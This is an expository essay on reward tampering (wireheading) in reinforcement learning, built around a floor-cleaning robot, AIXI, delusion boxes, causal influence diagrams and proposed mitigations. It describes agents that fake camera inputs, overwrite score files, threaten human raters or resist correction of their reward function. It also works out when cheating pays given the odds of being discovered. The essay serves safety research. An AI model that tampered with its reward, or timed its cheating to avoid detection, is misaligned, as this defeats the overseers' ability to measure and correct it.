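# How much self-knowledge an agent needs to interfere with its own reward

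## Reward, the path it travels, and agents placed outside their world

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions. After each action, it receives information about its surroundings and a number, the reward, and over time it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The designers choose the reward to stand for something they care about, such as a clean floor or a won game. But the agent receives only the number, which has to reach it by some physical route. An agent that gains control of part of that route can raise its reward without doing the job. This is reward intervention, also known as wireheading or reward tampering.

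Suppose a robot cleans a floor while a person in another room watches the floor through a camera. Every ten minutes, the person types a score from 0 to 10 into a file on a shared computer, and a script sends that number to the robot as its reward. The robot has an arm and a network connection, so besides cleaning the floor, it could turn the camera toward a spotless corner, bully the person into typing higher numbers, or open the file and type a 10 itself. To cheat in one of these ways, the robot may need to understand the file but almost nothing about itself. Many people first assume that it must understand its own program, because it would be scheming about its own reward. The best theoretical evidence that it needs so little self-knowledge comes from an idealised agent that has no way of representing itself.

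### The reward chain

In the standard formal model, which Hutter (2003) describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent and an environment take turns. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, and the environment responds with a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. The model includes these inputs but no cameras or files. The agent's task is to maximize the sum of its rewards. Apart from the reward, the agent and environment are nearly symmetrical, since each reads what the other writes. Hutter breaks the symmetry because people will eventually be the environment, and they will want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is bad.

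In an actual building, the reward reaches the robot through several steps. The state of the floor affects the camera image, the image affects the person's judgement, the judgement affects the file, and the file affects what arrives at the robot's input. This sequence is the reward chain, and a link is any part of it that someone could change separately from the others. People are links too. Hutter notes that a sufficiently intelligent agent might raise its reward by manipulating or threatening its human teachers, and he regards this as a problem with any intelligence above the human level, not with one design in particular.

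Changing a link in the reward chain is different from doing well at a badly chosen task. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give the example of a robot whose designers hope it will explore. They reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and it soon discovers that turning in circles is the best policy. The reward chain still works, since the robot is moving and hitting nothing, but the designers rewarded the wrong thing. Ring and Orseau also mention an agent that reprograms the hardware that hands out its reward. In that case, the reward no longer depends on the behaviour it was meant to measure.

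Some cases are close to the line. If the cleaning robot sweeps dirt under a rug, the camera, the person and the file still work as before, and the problem is that the score only ever depended on visible dirt. If the robot tilts the camera away from the dirt, it has changed one of those links. The distinction matters because a robot can learn to circle through trial and error with its wheels, but to tilt the camera on purpose it needs some belief about how the camera affects the score.

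The word "wireheading" goes back to an experiment on rats. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, traces the idea to a 1954 paper by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which a rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire to the reward centre of its brain. Presumably the rat had no theory of its brain. It had learned that pushing the bar was followed by something it would work to get again. But the experimenters had built the bar and run the wire, so the experiment is evidence of how little an animal must know to use such a link, and much weaker evidence of whether an agent could find one unaided. Hibbard adds that the parallel is exact only for agents with a reward signal. An agent that pursues a goal without one has no obvious counterpart to the wire.

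### AIXI

AIXI is Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. He wanted an agent that could do well without knowing in advance what sort of world it was in, assuming only that some computer program could generate that world.

AIXI treats an environment as a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. AIXI begins by considering every possible program, including one that simulates a room with a dirty floor, a camera and a score file, and another that outputs the same percept forever, whatever the agent does.

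It gives shorter programs more weight, which formalizes Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Before any evidence comes in, a program *q* has the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

After each cycle, AIXI keeps only the programs that, given its actions so far, would have output exactly the percepts it has received. The relative weights of the remaining programs don't change. Since the reward is part of the percept, AIXI discards a program that gets every camera image right but one reward wrong. AIXI therefore cannot learn about its world without also learning which rewards follow which actions.

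To choose an action, AIXI looks ahead to some future cycle *m*, its horizon. It considers every policy, meaning every rule for picking actions in the light of what has happened so far, and works out how much reward that policy would collect in each surviving program. It averages these totals using the weights, finds the policy with the highest average, and takes the first action that policy prescribes. Then a new percept arrives and the whole calculation starts over. With the action written as *a*, Hutter's rule for cycle *k* is

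$$a_k = \arg\max_{a}\ \max_{p}\ \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, V^{pq}_{km}$$

Here *p* runs over the policies that agree with the agent's past actions and take action *a* next, and *q* runs over the programs that reproduce its past percepts. The value $V^{pq}_{km}$ is the total reward from cycle *k* to cycle *m* when policy *p* interacts with environment *q*.

Suppose, for example, that only two programs have survived, one 20 bits long and the other 22. Their weights are in a ratio of four to one, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. In the shorter program, the floor gets clean only if the robot sweeps it. Sweeping brings a total reward of 6 and staying in the dock brings 2. In the longer program, a human cleaner comes at night and does a far better job if the robot keeps out of the way, so sweeping brings 1 and staying docked brings 9. The expected reward is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.0 for sweeping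 and 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4 for staying docked, so the robot sweeps. One night the cleaner comes in, which rules out the shorter program because it had predicted an empty room. From then on, the robot stays in its dock.

The totals in that calculation include only reward, so if a surviving program predicts a 10 whenever the robot types a 10 into the score file, that 10 counts as much as one earned by cleaning.

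### Outside the world

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on tapes. They share two tapes, one carrying actions from the agent to the environment and the other carrying percepts back. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot reach. The environment can therefore affect the agent only by sending percepts, and it cannot read or damage the agent's reasoning.

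An agent defined this way is called a Cartesian agent, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. *The Problem with AIXI*, a wiki page on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, describes a Cartesian barrier that lets through only sensory bits and action bits. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of what changes when an agent is part of the world it acts on, uses the word "dualistic" instead and gives the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. The survey's other character, Emmy, acts in the real world. She is made of the same stuff as the things around her, and whatever can happen to them can happen to her.

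Another reason AIXI does not find itself in its world is that it is uncomputable. Its rule sums over all programs, including programs that run forever without printing their next percept, and no general procedure can distinguish those from programs that are merely slow. So no program can carry out the rule exactly. But every environment AIXI considers is a program, and a program that contained a working AIXI would have to compute AIXI. None of the environments it considers can therefore contain it. *Embedded Agency* describes the agent as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than its environment.

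AIXI can still have detailed and accurate beliefs about a camera, a score file, a network cable and a person typing numbers. A program can simulate the first three, at least given the unlimited computing power that AIXI has by definition. It can also simulate the person, if one accepts Hutter's view that the part of the world relevant to humans is mostly computable. AIXI can even have beliefs about the robot's body. In a program that simulates the room, the robot's processor may appear as a warm metal box wired to an arm. But the program does not contain the calculation that decides how the arm will move, because the moves come in from outside, on the action tape.

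Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which limits the length and running time of its candidate programs. Its computing time still grows exponentially with the permitted length, so it would be impractical for much beyond toy problems. If somebody did build one, it would be a physical object, and the world could affect it in ways that bypass its percepts. It would be part of its world, like Emmy, but would reason as if it were outside it, like Alexei.

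### Whether AIXI would seize its reward

Hutter himself wrote in 2003 that where there are no humans to manipulate, AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback." He expected that it would probably resist, much as most people stay away from hard drugs, because hacking would be unlikely to help its long-term survival. But survival is not part of AIXI's rule. It matters only insofar as it brings more reward before the horizon, so an agent that could tamper safely would not have this reason to hold back. The anvil problem raises a further worry, that an agent of this kind cannot properly foresee what smashing its own hardware would do to it. Whether AIXI hacks its reward or not, Hutter's argument depends on a forecast of future rewards and does not require AIXI to know its own program.

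Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, was more pessimistic. According to LessWrong (2013), he argued well before Ring and Orseau that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and that its users would then fail to teach it what they intended through that channel. The cited message is in the SL4 mailing list archive, apparently from January 2005.

Ring and Orseau formalized the idea. They called the usual assumption that agents exist outside their environment strong and unrealistic, and they added a "delusion box" to the environment, a device that lets the agent rewrite its percepts before receiving them. Their AIXI-like reinforcement learner uses the box to give itself the maximum reward. In this part of their paper, nothing in the environment can reach the agent's code, so the agent tampers with its reward while a Cartesian barrier still separates it from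 the environment.

### What the robot would have to know

"Knowing about one's own reward" can mean several things, and the dispute is hard to follow until they come apart.

The robot might have a *channel model*, which consists of beliefs about how its actions change some link and how its reward depends on that link. For the score file, it needs only two beliefs: that typing in the file changes the number stored there, and that it receives that number as reward. A robot could believe both without knowing what the camera is for.

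If the building held twelve robots, with twelve score files in the same folder, a robot could understand how the files work and still not know which one is its own. It would lack *self-location*, the knowledge of which channel in the world delivers its own reward, and might write tens in another robot's file. Self-location is self-knowledge only in a thin sense, like knowing which of several identical coats is yours.

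A *self-model* is more demanding. It consists of beliefs about the computation that selects the robot's actions, such as that it compares forecasts of reward, that it runs on the processor in the robot's chassis, or that further training will change what it chooses next week. People who ask whether the robot must understand its own program are asking whether it needs a self-model.

The thesis is that a channel model is enough, or nearly enough, for an agent to intervene on its reward. The qualification is there because the robot in the twelve-files case also needs self-location, and a robot starting a plan with many steps may need some expectation about whether it will continue the plan.

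AIXI is an awkward case for the argument that an agent with no representation of itself cannot plan to change its own reward. The argument is appealing partly because a plan to raise *my* reward seems to include me, so an agent without a self-representation would have nothing to aim at. But AIXI's rule includes no representation of an owner. Every candidate program predicts the reward in the percept, AIXI ranks its actions by that reward, and no other agent's reward enters the sum. A critic can fairly reply that this is true by stipulation. Hutter labelled part of the input tape "reward" and connected the tape to the agent, so the definition may already contain some of the self-knowledge in question, which a robot with a folder full of score files would not be given.

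Physically, reward ends up in some register or memory cell inside the machine, and an agent does seem to need some knowledge of its own insides to alter it there. It doesn't need that knowledge to change the camera, the person or the score file, which are all outside the robot, and changing any one of them can be enough to raise the reward.

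## What an agent must know about a link to control its reward

A robot that can reach its score file may never write in it, or may write in it only by accident. For the robot to type a 10 there as part of a plan to get more reward, four things have to be true:

- Some action open to the robot changes the file.
- The robot's reward depends on the file.
- The robot believes both of these things.
- The robot chooses its actions for the reward they will bring.

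The same conditions apply to any other link. Access and dependence are facts about the building, and the robot's beliefs about them make up its channel model. The motive is a fact about the robot's design, but the robot doesn't have to know it, just as AIXI doesn't need beliefs about its own rule for choosing actions.

An agent can have reason to interfere with its reward even if it is far from certain that it can control it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes two models of the world that might both fit an agent's experience, neither of which has to describe the agent's own program. In one, reward depends on what an operator types or on what a camera records, so the agent does best by taking over the keyboard or the camera. In the other, reward reflects how satisfied the operators are, and taking over the keyboard would earn little. An agent that averages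 over both models would gain by trying the keyboard to find out which is right. A sufficiently pessimistic agent, which judges an action by its lowest value under any plausible model, would leave the keyboard alone.

The intervention must also yield more reward than honest work. Africa and Ting (2025) prove in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that it always does in one simple case. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action, available in every situation, manipulates the measurement and always yields a reward of 1, while honest actions yield at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1. The agent multiplies each later reward by a further factor $\gamma$, also less than 1. Manipulating forever is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most any policy could earn. An agent that works honestly for one step, and does as well as possible afterwards, gets at most $r_{\text{task}}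 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so it loses at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. If honest actions yield at most 0.6 on average, an honest step loses the agent at least 0.4. Most interventions are less reliable, because they can fail and people can notice them.

### One probability for everything downstream

To forecast its reward, the robot seems to need a model of everything between the score file and the moment the reward arrives, including some of its own hardware. It can do without one. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the value of an action *a* to a reinforcement learner as

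$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s)\, r$$

Here $B(s \mid a)$ is the agent's probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and $B(r \mid s)$ is its probability of receiving reward *r* in that state. In the paper, *s* is the state of the whole environment. The same sum works when *s* is the state of a single link, as long as the action affects reward only through that link.

Suppose the network delivers 98% of the scores in the file, and the robot's input port accepts 99% of those. A 10 in the file then produces a reward of 10 about 97% of the time (0.98 × 0.99), and otherwise nothing arrives. An engineer could calculate this from the two components. The robot can estimate the same number by counting how often a 10 in the file has been followed by a 10 at its input, without knowing that the network or port exists. Either way, the expected reward from typing a 10 is about 9.7.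 The robot's own input port is therefore part of $B(r \mid s)$, along with the script and the cable.

A property called d-separation makes this possible. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, illustrate it with a fitness tracker that counts steps and a program that estimates walking distance from the step count alone. Anyone who already has the step count learns nothing more about the wearer's activity from the estimate. Similarly, if the robot's action can affect its reward only through the file, a robot that knows what is in the file learns nothing more about the coming reward from knowing who typed it.

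The summary can fail in several ways. The robot needs the probability of reward when it sets the link to a given state, which may differ from the probability when it finds the link in that state. For example, a lamp in the rater's office may be on whenever the rater is working, so high scores arrive only when the lamp is lit, but switching it on at night will not produce any. The robot's action may also have a side effect further down the chain, such as unplugging the network cable when it pulls the computer closer to type. Or the robot may try a value it has never seen in the file, such as 1000, and the script may reject it. Finally, people may respond to the tampering by moving the scores to another file, which makes the old probability out of date.

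More knowledge of the building and the people in it would fix all of these problems. It would not be enough if the intervention damaged the machinery that chooses the robot's actions. The next reward might arrive as predicted, but later rewards depend on what the robot does next, which a forecast based on the file leaves out.

### A hundred steps with a picture and a camera

Suppose the robot has 100 steps left and earns a reward of 0.6 a step for honest cleaning, for a total of 60. It can instead hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera. This works with probability 0.8, in which case the robot earns 0.9 a step until somebody notices. If the trick fails or somebody notices it, the robot earns nothing from then on.

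Let *d* be the chance of discovery after each step. The expected total from the photograph is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times \frac{1-(1-d)^{100}}{d}$$

The fraction is the expected number of paid steps, given that the photograph works at all.

| Chance of discovery per step | Expected paid steps if it works | Expected reward from the photograph | Expected reward from cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.9 | 14.3 | 60 |
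| 1% | 63.4 | 45.6 | 60 |
| 0.38% | 83.3 | 60.0 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 95.2 | 68.5 | 60 |

The robot should clean if the chance of discovery is 5% per step, but hold up the photograph if it is 0.1%. The choice changes at about 0.38%, or roughly one chance in 260. Other facts about the channel could also change it. For example, even at 0.1%, the robot should clean if the photograph works less than about 70% of the time.

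At 5%, the robot still has a reason to use the photograph near the end, when it has little future reward to lose. A single step with the photograph is worth 0.72 on average, more than a step of cleaning. The best plan of this kind is to clean for 96 steps and hold up the photograph for the last four, which gives an expected reward of 60.27. An agent like AIXI, which recalculates at every step, would switch to the photograph at step 97 without having to plan it in advance.

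The calculation uses no facts about the robot's program. The 0.6 comes closest, because it depends on how well the robot cleans, but the robot can get that number from its past scores, much as a runner can know her usual time without knowing any physiology.

Changing the penalty for an intervention has also changed the behaviour of trained agents. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, received a signal that they could fill themselves. They ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved. When the reset carried a modest penalty, they solved the task. Solving it was optimal at every setting tested, so trained agents don't always make the optimal choice found by a calculation like the one above.

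### A camera, a button, a rater and a score file

What the robot has to know depends on the link. Suppose the person in another version of the building rewards the robot by pressing a button on the wall instead of typing a score.

| Link | What the robot must believe | What it can leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Which images lead to high reward, and how to put one before the lens | That a person is watching, that a score file exists |
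| Button | That reward follows a press, and how to reach the button | What the button is for, how the wiring works, who usually presses it |
| Rater | What would make this person give higher scores | How the camera works, how the scores travel |
| Score file | Where the file is, what the script accepts and when it reads the file | What the floor looks like, why the person gives the scores they do |

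Controlling the button requires the least knowledge. A robot that has bumped into it a few times and received reward each time knows most of what it needs. Controlling the rater requires the most, because the robot has to predict how another mind will react. To threaten someone, it also has to foresee what that person will expect it to do, so it needs some idea of how it appears to others. Even so, this is knowledge of its body and reputation. A robot could know that people find its arm frightening without knowing how it decides where to move the arm.

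The link's position in the chain also matters. If the robot types a number into the file, that number replaces the person's judgement of the floor, so the robot can ignore everything earlier in the chain. A photograph in front of the camera works only if the person sees it and believes it, so it fails if she goes on holiday or comes downstairs to check.

Keeping control of a link for a long time takes much more knowledge than changing it once. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* raises the possibility that an agent could keep stable control of its reward only by controlling all existing infrastructure. An agent with that aim would have to know who might repair the camera, who pays for the electricity and who could switch off the computer. It would be learning a great deal about the world, but perhaps nothing about its own program. The 100-step example represents all of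 these threats by the chance of discovery.

### Causal influence diagrams

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to analyse interventions of this kind. In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision, a diamond for something the agent is trying to maximize, and a circle for any other variable. A solid arrow means one variable can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides.

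For the cleaning robot, the intended route runs

action → floor → camera image → person's score → file → reward.

Three more arrows run from the action directly to the camera image, the person's score and the file, and each creates a shorter route to reward.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase its observed reward. So controlling a variable can be useful in this way only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the agent's action to its reward. The score file lies on such a path, but the lamp in the rater's office does not, even if the robot can switch it on and off, because no arrow leads from the lamp toward the reward.

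Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this precise for a single decision. Suppose that the agent is following an optimal policy, and imagine changing its decision to *d* while letting the change affect only one variable, *X*. Everything else responds to the change in *X*, but otherwise stays as it would have been. If the expected utility would differ for some *d*, whichever optimal policy the agent was following, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X*:

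$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \text{pa}]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, "pa" is the information the agent has, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility when *X* takes the value it would have had under decision *d*. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through *X* to utility.

"Allows" is weaker than "creates" because an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another, and the strength of that dependence may be zero. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot establish that one exists. It also doesn't show the relative strength of different incentives. In the photograph example, the robot should clean if the chance of discovery is 5% and cheat if it is 0.1%, but the diagram is the same in both cases. And a diagram can rule out an incentive in the real world only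 if no arrow is missing. Players of Super Mario World have found sequences of moves that make the game run arbitrary code, so an agent with only a game controller might be able to influence its score in a way that the designers left out of their diagram.

These diagrams represent the agent's decision as a square. They show the options and the available information, but not the computation that picks an option. An analyst can therefore find a tampering incentive without describing the agent's program. The diagram shows what would in fact raise reward, but not whether the agent knows about it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues leave open how capable an agent must be to exploit an opportunity to tamper. It may need advanced causal reasoning, or it may manage by some other means.

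### Tampering with the reward function or with its input

A reward function takes in information about the world and outputs a number. An agent can corrupt the function itself, or leave it unchanged and feed it false information. In the cleaning example, the person is the reward function. Bullying her into giving higher scores corrupts the function, and putting a photograph in front of the camera corrupts its input. Everitt and colleagues also count tampering with the function's output as reward function tampering, so typing a 10 into the file is in that category too.

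They illustrate both kinds in a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly starts out giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. Each number is stored on a tile, and the agent flips the number's sign by stepping on that tile. If the agent visits the user, the user sets both numbers correctly. An optimal reward maximizer sets both to +1, then pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

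In the other version, the reward function counts diamonds in the goal area, but its input covers only the four squares beside the agent. By stepping on a particular tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view of one of those squares, and the fake stays in view as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

Input tampering is hard to define because a camera still records whatever is in front of it when a photograph blocks its view. Relative to the full state of the world, the camera works as it did before. Everitt and colleagues therefore define the tampering by the relation between the input and the features that matter for the task. Here the relevant feature is the cleanliness of the floor, and the photograph breaks its relation to the input.

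The agent may also depend on the same observations as its reward function, in which case faking them can deprive it of information it needs. The cleaning robot has its own sensors, so it can cover the camera lens and still find its way around.

### Computing utility from a model of the world

An agent can know all of this and have no reason to use it. A reward maximizer has a reason to change the score file because its objective is the number it receives, but designers can give an agent a different objective, as Ring and Orseau did with their knowledge-seeking agent. Whether trained networks aim at reward is a separate, empirical question.

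*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes that an agent infer a model of the world from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and concludes that they are reasonably happy, and a film of happy dogs would not change his mind.

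Hibbard gives an example with three yes-or-no variables that follow a nearly fixed sequence, with a 1% chance of a deviation at each step. The agent can observe two of them and earns a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It also has a switch that replaces both of its readings with values of its own choosing, a simple delusion box. During a training period, the agent turns the switch on and off. Each time it turns the switch off, the readings are usually what they would have been if the sequence had kept running. The sequence must therefore have continued while the readings were fake, so the agent's model needs variables for the world that are separate from the readings.

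Hibbard proves that, given this model, the agent will keep the switch off. The agent knows exactly how to control its readings, but fake readings would not make its guesses correct. They would also make its guesses worse by hiding the occasional deviations. In a second example, the agent gets an average utility of 0.875 by continuing to observe and 0.5 by leaving the switch on.

The design requires a way to state the goal before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard gives the example of a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find matches for "John Smith" and "healthy" in its learned model, and it may find neither. Everitt and colleagues point out that retraining can break rewards based on an agent's beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence in a clean floor as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function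 written for the old model would favour the opposite behaviour. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is done, or there will be no reason for its beliefs to track this.

Hibbard supports this with two small examples, not a general proof for agents of this kind. If the world were perfectly predictable, the agent would have no reason to keep watching once it had learned the rules. It would also gain nothing from fake readings, because its utility depends on the modelled variable, not the reading.

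### Judging the future by the current reward function

Another approach keeps the reward function but changes which version of it the agent uses. An ordinary reward maximizer judges each future state by whatever reward function will be in place at that time. Write $\Theta_t$ for the function in place at time *t* and $S_t$ for the state of the world. At time *k*, the ordinary agent maximizes

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

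while an agent that uses current-reward-function optimization maximizes

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

If the ordinary agent can rewrite its reward function to give 10 for everything, it expects to receive 10 every time. The other agent evaluates the same plan with its current reward function, so a dirty floor scores no better than before. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, agents that can rewrite any part of their own code.

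The reward function may still change, for instance because the users correct it. The agent's later choices would then follow the new function and might undo its earlier work. Everitt and colleagues compare two ways agents can deal with this in the grid of rocks and diamonds, where the initial function wrongly rewards rocks. An agent that takes its own future choices into account tries to protect its current function, so it avoids both the tiles and the user and goes on collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though it will always use its current function has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds, as intended.

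In this example, resisting a correction takes more self-knowledge than tampering. The agent that protects its reward function must know how a change to the function would affect its later choices, because its route to reward in the diagram passes through its own next decision. The ordinary agent's tampering route goes from its action to the reward function and then directly to reward.

Everitt and colleagues' results require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. For the agent that considers its future choices, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen in the world. If others could read it, for example, an agent might change it to convince them that it was willing to cooperate.

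The approach does not stop an agent from corrupting the input. A current reward function that rates the floor from the camera image will give a high rating to a photograph of a clean floor. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, encountered this limit when they built a practical version. Before their system learns from a surprising new experience, it trains two copies of itself, one with the experience and one without. It then uses its current estimates of reward and value to score the behaviour each copy has learned, and discards the experience if including it would lower the score.

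In four grid worlds and three simulated-robot tasks, the system performed about as well as an agent trained on the true objective, while the ordinary learners exploited the flaws in their rewards. One grid world had tomatoes to water and a bucket that made every square look like a watered tomato. There, the system reduced reward hacking only when the experimenters gave it a world model that tracked the real tomatoes. It also needed some initial experience free of reward hacking, without which it did no better than the ordinary learner.

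This system avoids tampering partly by forecasting its own learning, which the ordinary learners did not need to do. When the experimenters shortened the forecast to a single training update, the protection became unreliable. But a simpler version made no forecasts and still matched the agent trained on the true objective in five of the seven tasks. It learned a reward model from the initial experience and then froze it. Forecasting helped most where the frozen model was wrong.

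### Treating reward as evidence

Designers use reward partly because they can't write down everything they want. In value reinforcement learning, Everitt and Hutter keep the reward signal but change its role. The agent assumes there is some true utility function, which it doesn't know, and treats each reward as evidence about that function.

Treating reward as evidence about the correct utility function doesn't, on its own, stop an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose a chess agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to the utility function $u_1$, which gives losing a value of −1, and 1/3 to $u_2$, which gives losing a value of +1. Both give a neutral position a value of 0. The agent could lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to report 1. It would then treat the fake reward as proof that $u_2$ is correct and give the loss a value of 1, having tampered with the evidence to favour the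 goal that is easier to satisfy.

Everitt and Hutter's solution restricts which actions the agent may consider. The agent predicts its reward in two ways. $B(r \mid s)$ is its forecast of the reward that will actually arrive, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the prediction that follows from its beliefs about which utility function is correct. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action might lead to. If the agent has rigged its sensor, it can be certain that a 1 will arrive. But if it has no idea which positions are good, its beliefs about utility don't make a reward of 1 especially likely. The predictions then disagree, so the agent may not take the action.

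The restriction removes received reward from the agent's objective. Before it applies, the value of an action is

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} C(u \mid s,r)\, u(s)$$

where *u* runs over the possible utility functions. For a permitted action, $C(r \mid s)$ can replace $B(r \mid s)$. Summing over the possible rewards then gives back the agent's original belief $C(u)$, because the evidence that an agent expects to see cannot shift its belief on average. What remains is

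$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} C(u)\, u(s)$$

By this measure, losing on purpose is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the neutral position is worth 0. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can't gain by choosing in advance what it will learn from them.

The designers must supply initial beliefs about utility that match the agent's reward predictions wherever the channel is working properly. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving these beliefs from a few situations in which the designers are sure nobody has interfered. The designers don't have to list the forbidden actions or be able to tell from the agent's internal states whether it has tampered with a sensor. Everitt and Hutter's theory covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and they leave longer sequences as an open problem. The theory removes only the incentive to tamper, so the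 agent could still damage a sensor by accident.

They tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states, in which the agent could go directly to any state and some states falsified the reward. The reward maximizer always chose a state that gave the maximum reward of 3, whatever the true reward was. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with accurate rewards. The two agents had the same beliefs about which states falsified the reward and how.

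## The delusion box: agents that rewrite their own inputs

A delusion box lets an agent control every input it receives, and nobody can interfere. A robot that types a 10 into its score file controls only that number, and only until the script, the network or someone in the building changes it. Ring and Orseau compared four agents with different aims, none of which can find its own program anywhere in its environment, and argued that three of them would use the box.

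### Three equations, four agents

Like AIXI, each agent weighs the programs that fit its history *h*, which lists all its observations and actions so far. Its prior probability for a program is ρ, which need not favour short programs as AIXI's does. Write *ha* for the history followed by an action *a*, and *hao* for the same history followed by an observation *o*. The agent then chooses its action with three equations:

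$$a_{t_h} = \arg\max_{a}\ v_{t_h}(ha)$$

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\, u(h) + \max_{a}\ v_t(ha)$$

Under the top equation, the agent takes the action with the highest value. The middle one defines the value of an action as an average over the observations that might follow it, weighted by their probability. The bottom one defines the value of a whole history as the utility *u* at that moment, multiplied by a weight *w* that depends on how far off the moment is, plus the value of the best action available next. Here *t* is the time at which the agent is deciding, and |*h*| is the length of the history. Because action values and history values depend on each other, the agent has to work through a branching tree of possible futures.

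The four agents differ only in *u* and *w*.

| Agent | Utility | Weight on future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | 1 up to a fixed horizon *m*, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once, and otherwise 0 | Halves with each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each correct prediction of its next observation, and otherwise 0 | 1 up to a fixed horizon *m*, then 0 |
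| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(*h*), so it prefers histories that had a low prior probability | 1 for a single step, *m* steps ahead, and 0 for all others |

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but its goal is still a condition on its observations. A robot designed this way to seek a clean floor would instead seek a certain series of camera images.

### Putting the box in place

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. For the cleaning robot, the inner environment would be the whole building, including the floor, the camera, the person and the score file. It outputs an observation $o^e_t$, which passes through the box on its way to the agent:

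$$o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t)$$

Each of the agent's actions has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, where $d_t$ is a program for the box to run at that step and $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action, such as sweeping. At the start, the box runs a program that passes every observation through unchanged.

Suppose the building outputs an image of a dirty floor and a reward of 0.3. If the agent has sent the box a program that keeps the image and sets the reward to 1, the agent receives the same image with a reward of 1. The inner environment has no access to this program, so nobody in the building can read it or switch it off.

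The box can change what the agent receives but not the three equations. Whether such an agent still counts as outside its environment depends on the definition. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) call an agent dualistic only if its actions affect nothing but the state of the environment. By that definition, an agent with a delusion box is partially embedded, because it can also affect its own percepts. But the environment cannot affect its reasoning, just as it cannot affect AIXI's.

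### When the reinforcement learner uses the box

Statement 1 in the paper is that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box to maximize its utility. Let *P*(DB) be the agent's probability that its environment contains a delusion box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if there is a box but the agent doesn't use it. All values are per step, so the agent can get at most 1.

If the agent uses the box and the box exists, it gets 1 every time. If there is no box, it might get nothing. Using the box is therefore worth more than

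$$P(DB) \times 1$$

If the agent doesn't use the box, it gets $\bar r$ on average in a world with a box, and no more than 1 in a world without one. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth less than

$$P(DB)\,\bar r + (1 - P(DB)) \times 1 = 1 - P(DB)(1-\bar r)$$

The agent will use the box, at the latest, when the lower limit for using it passes the upper limit for leaving it alone. That happens when

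$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

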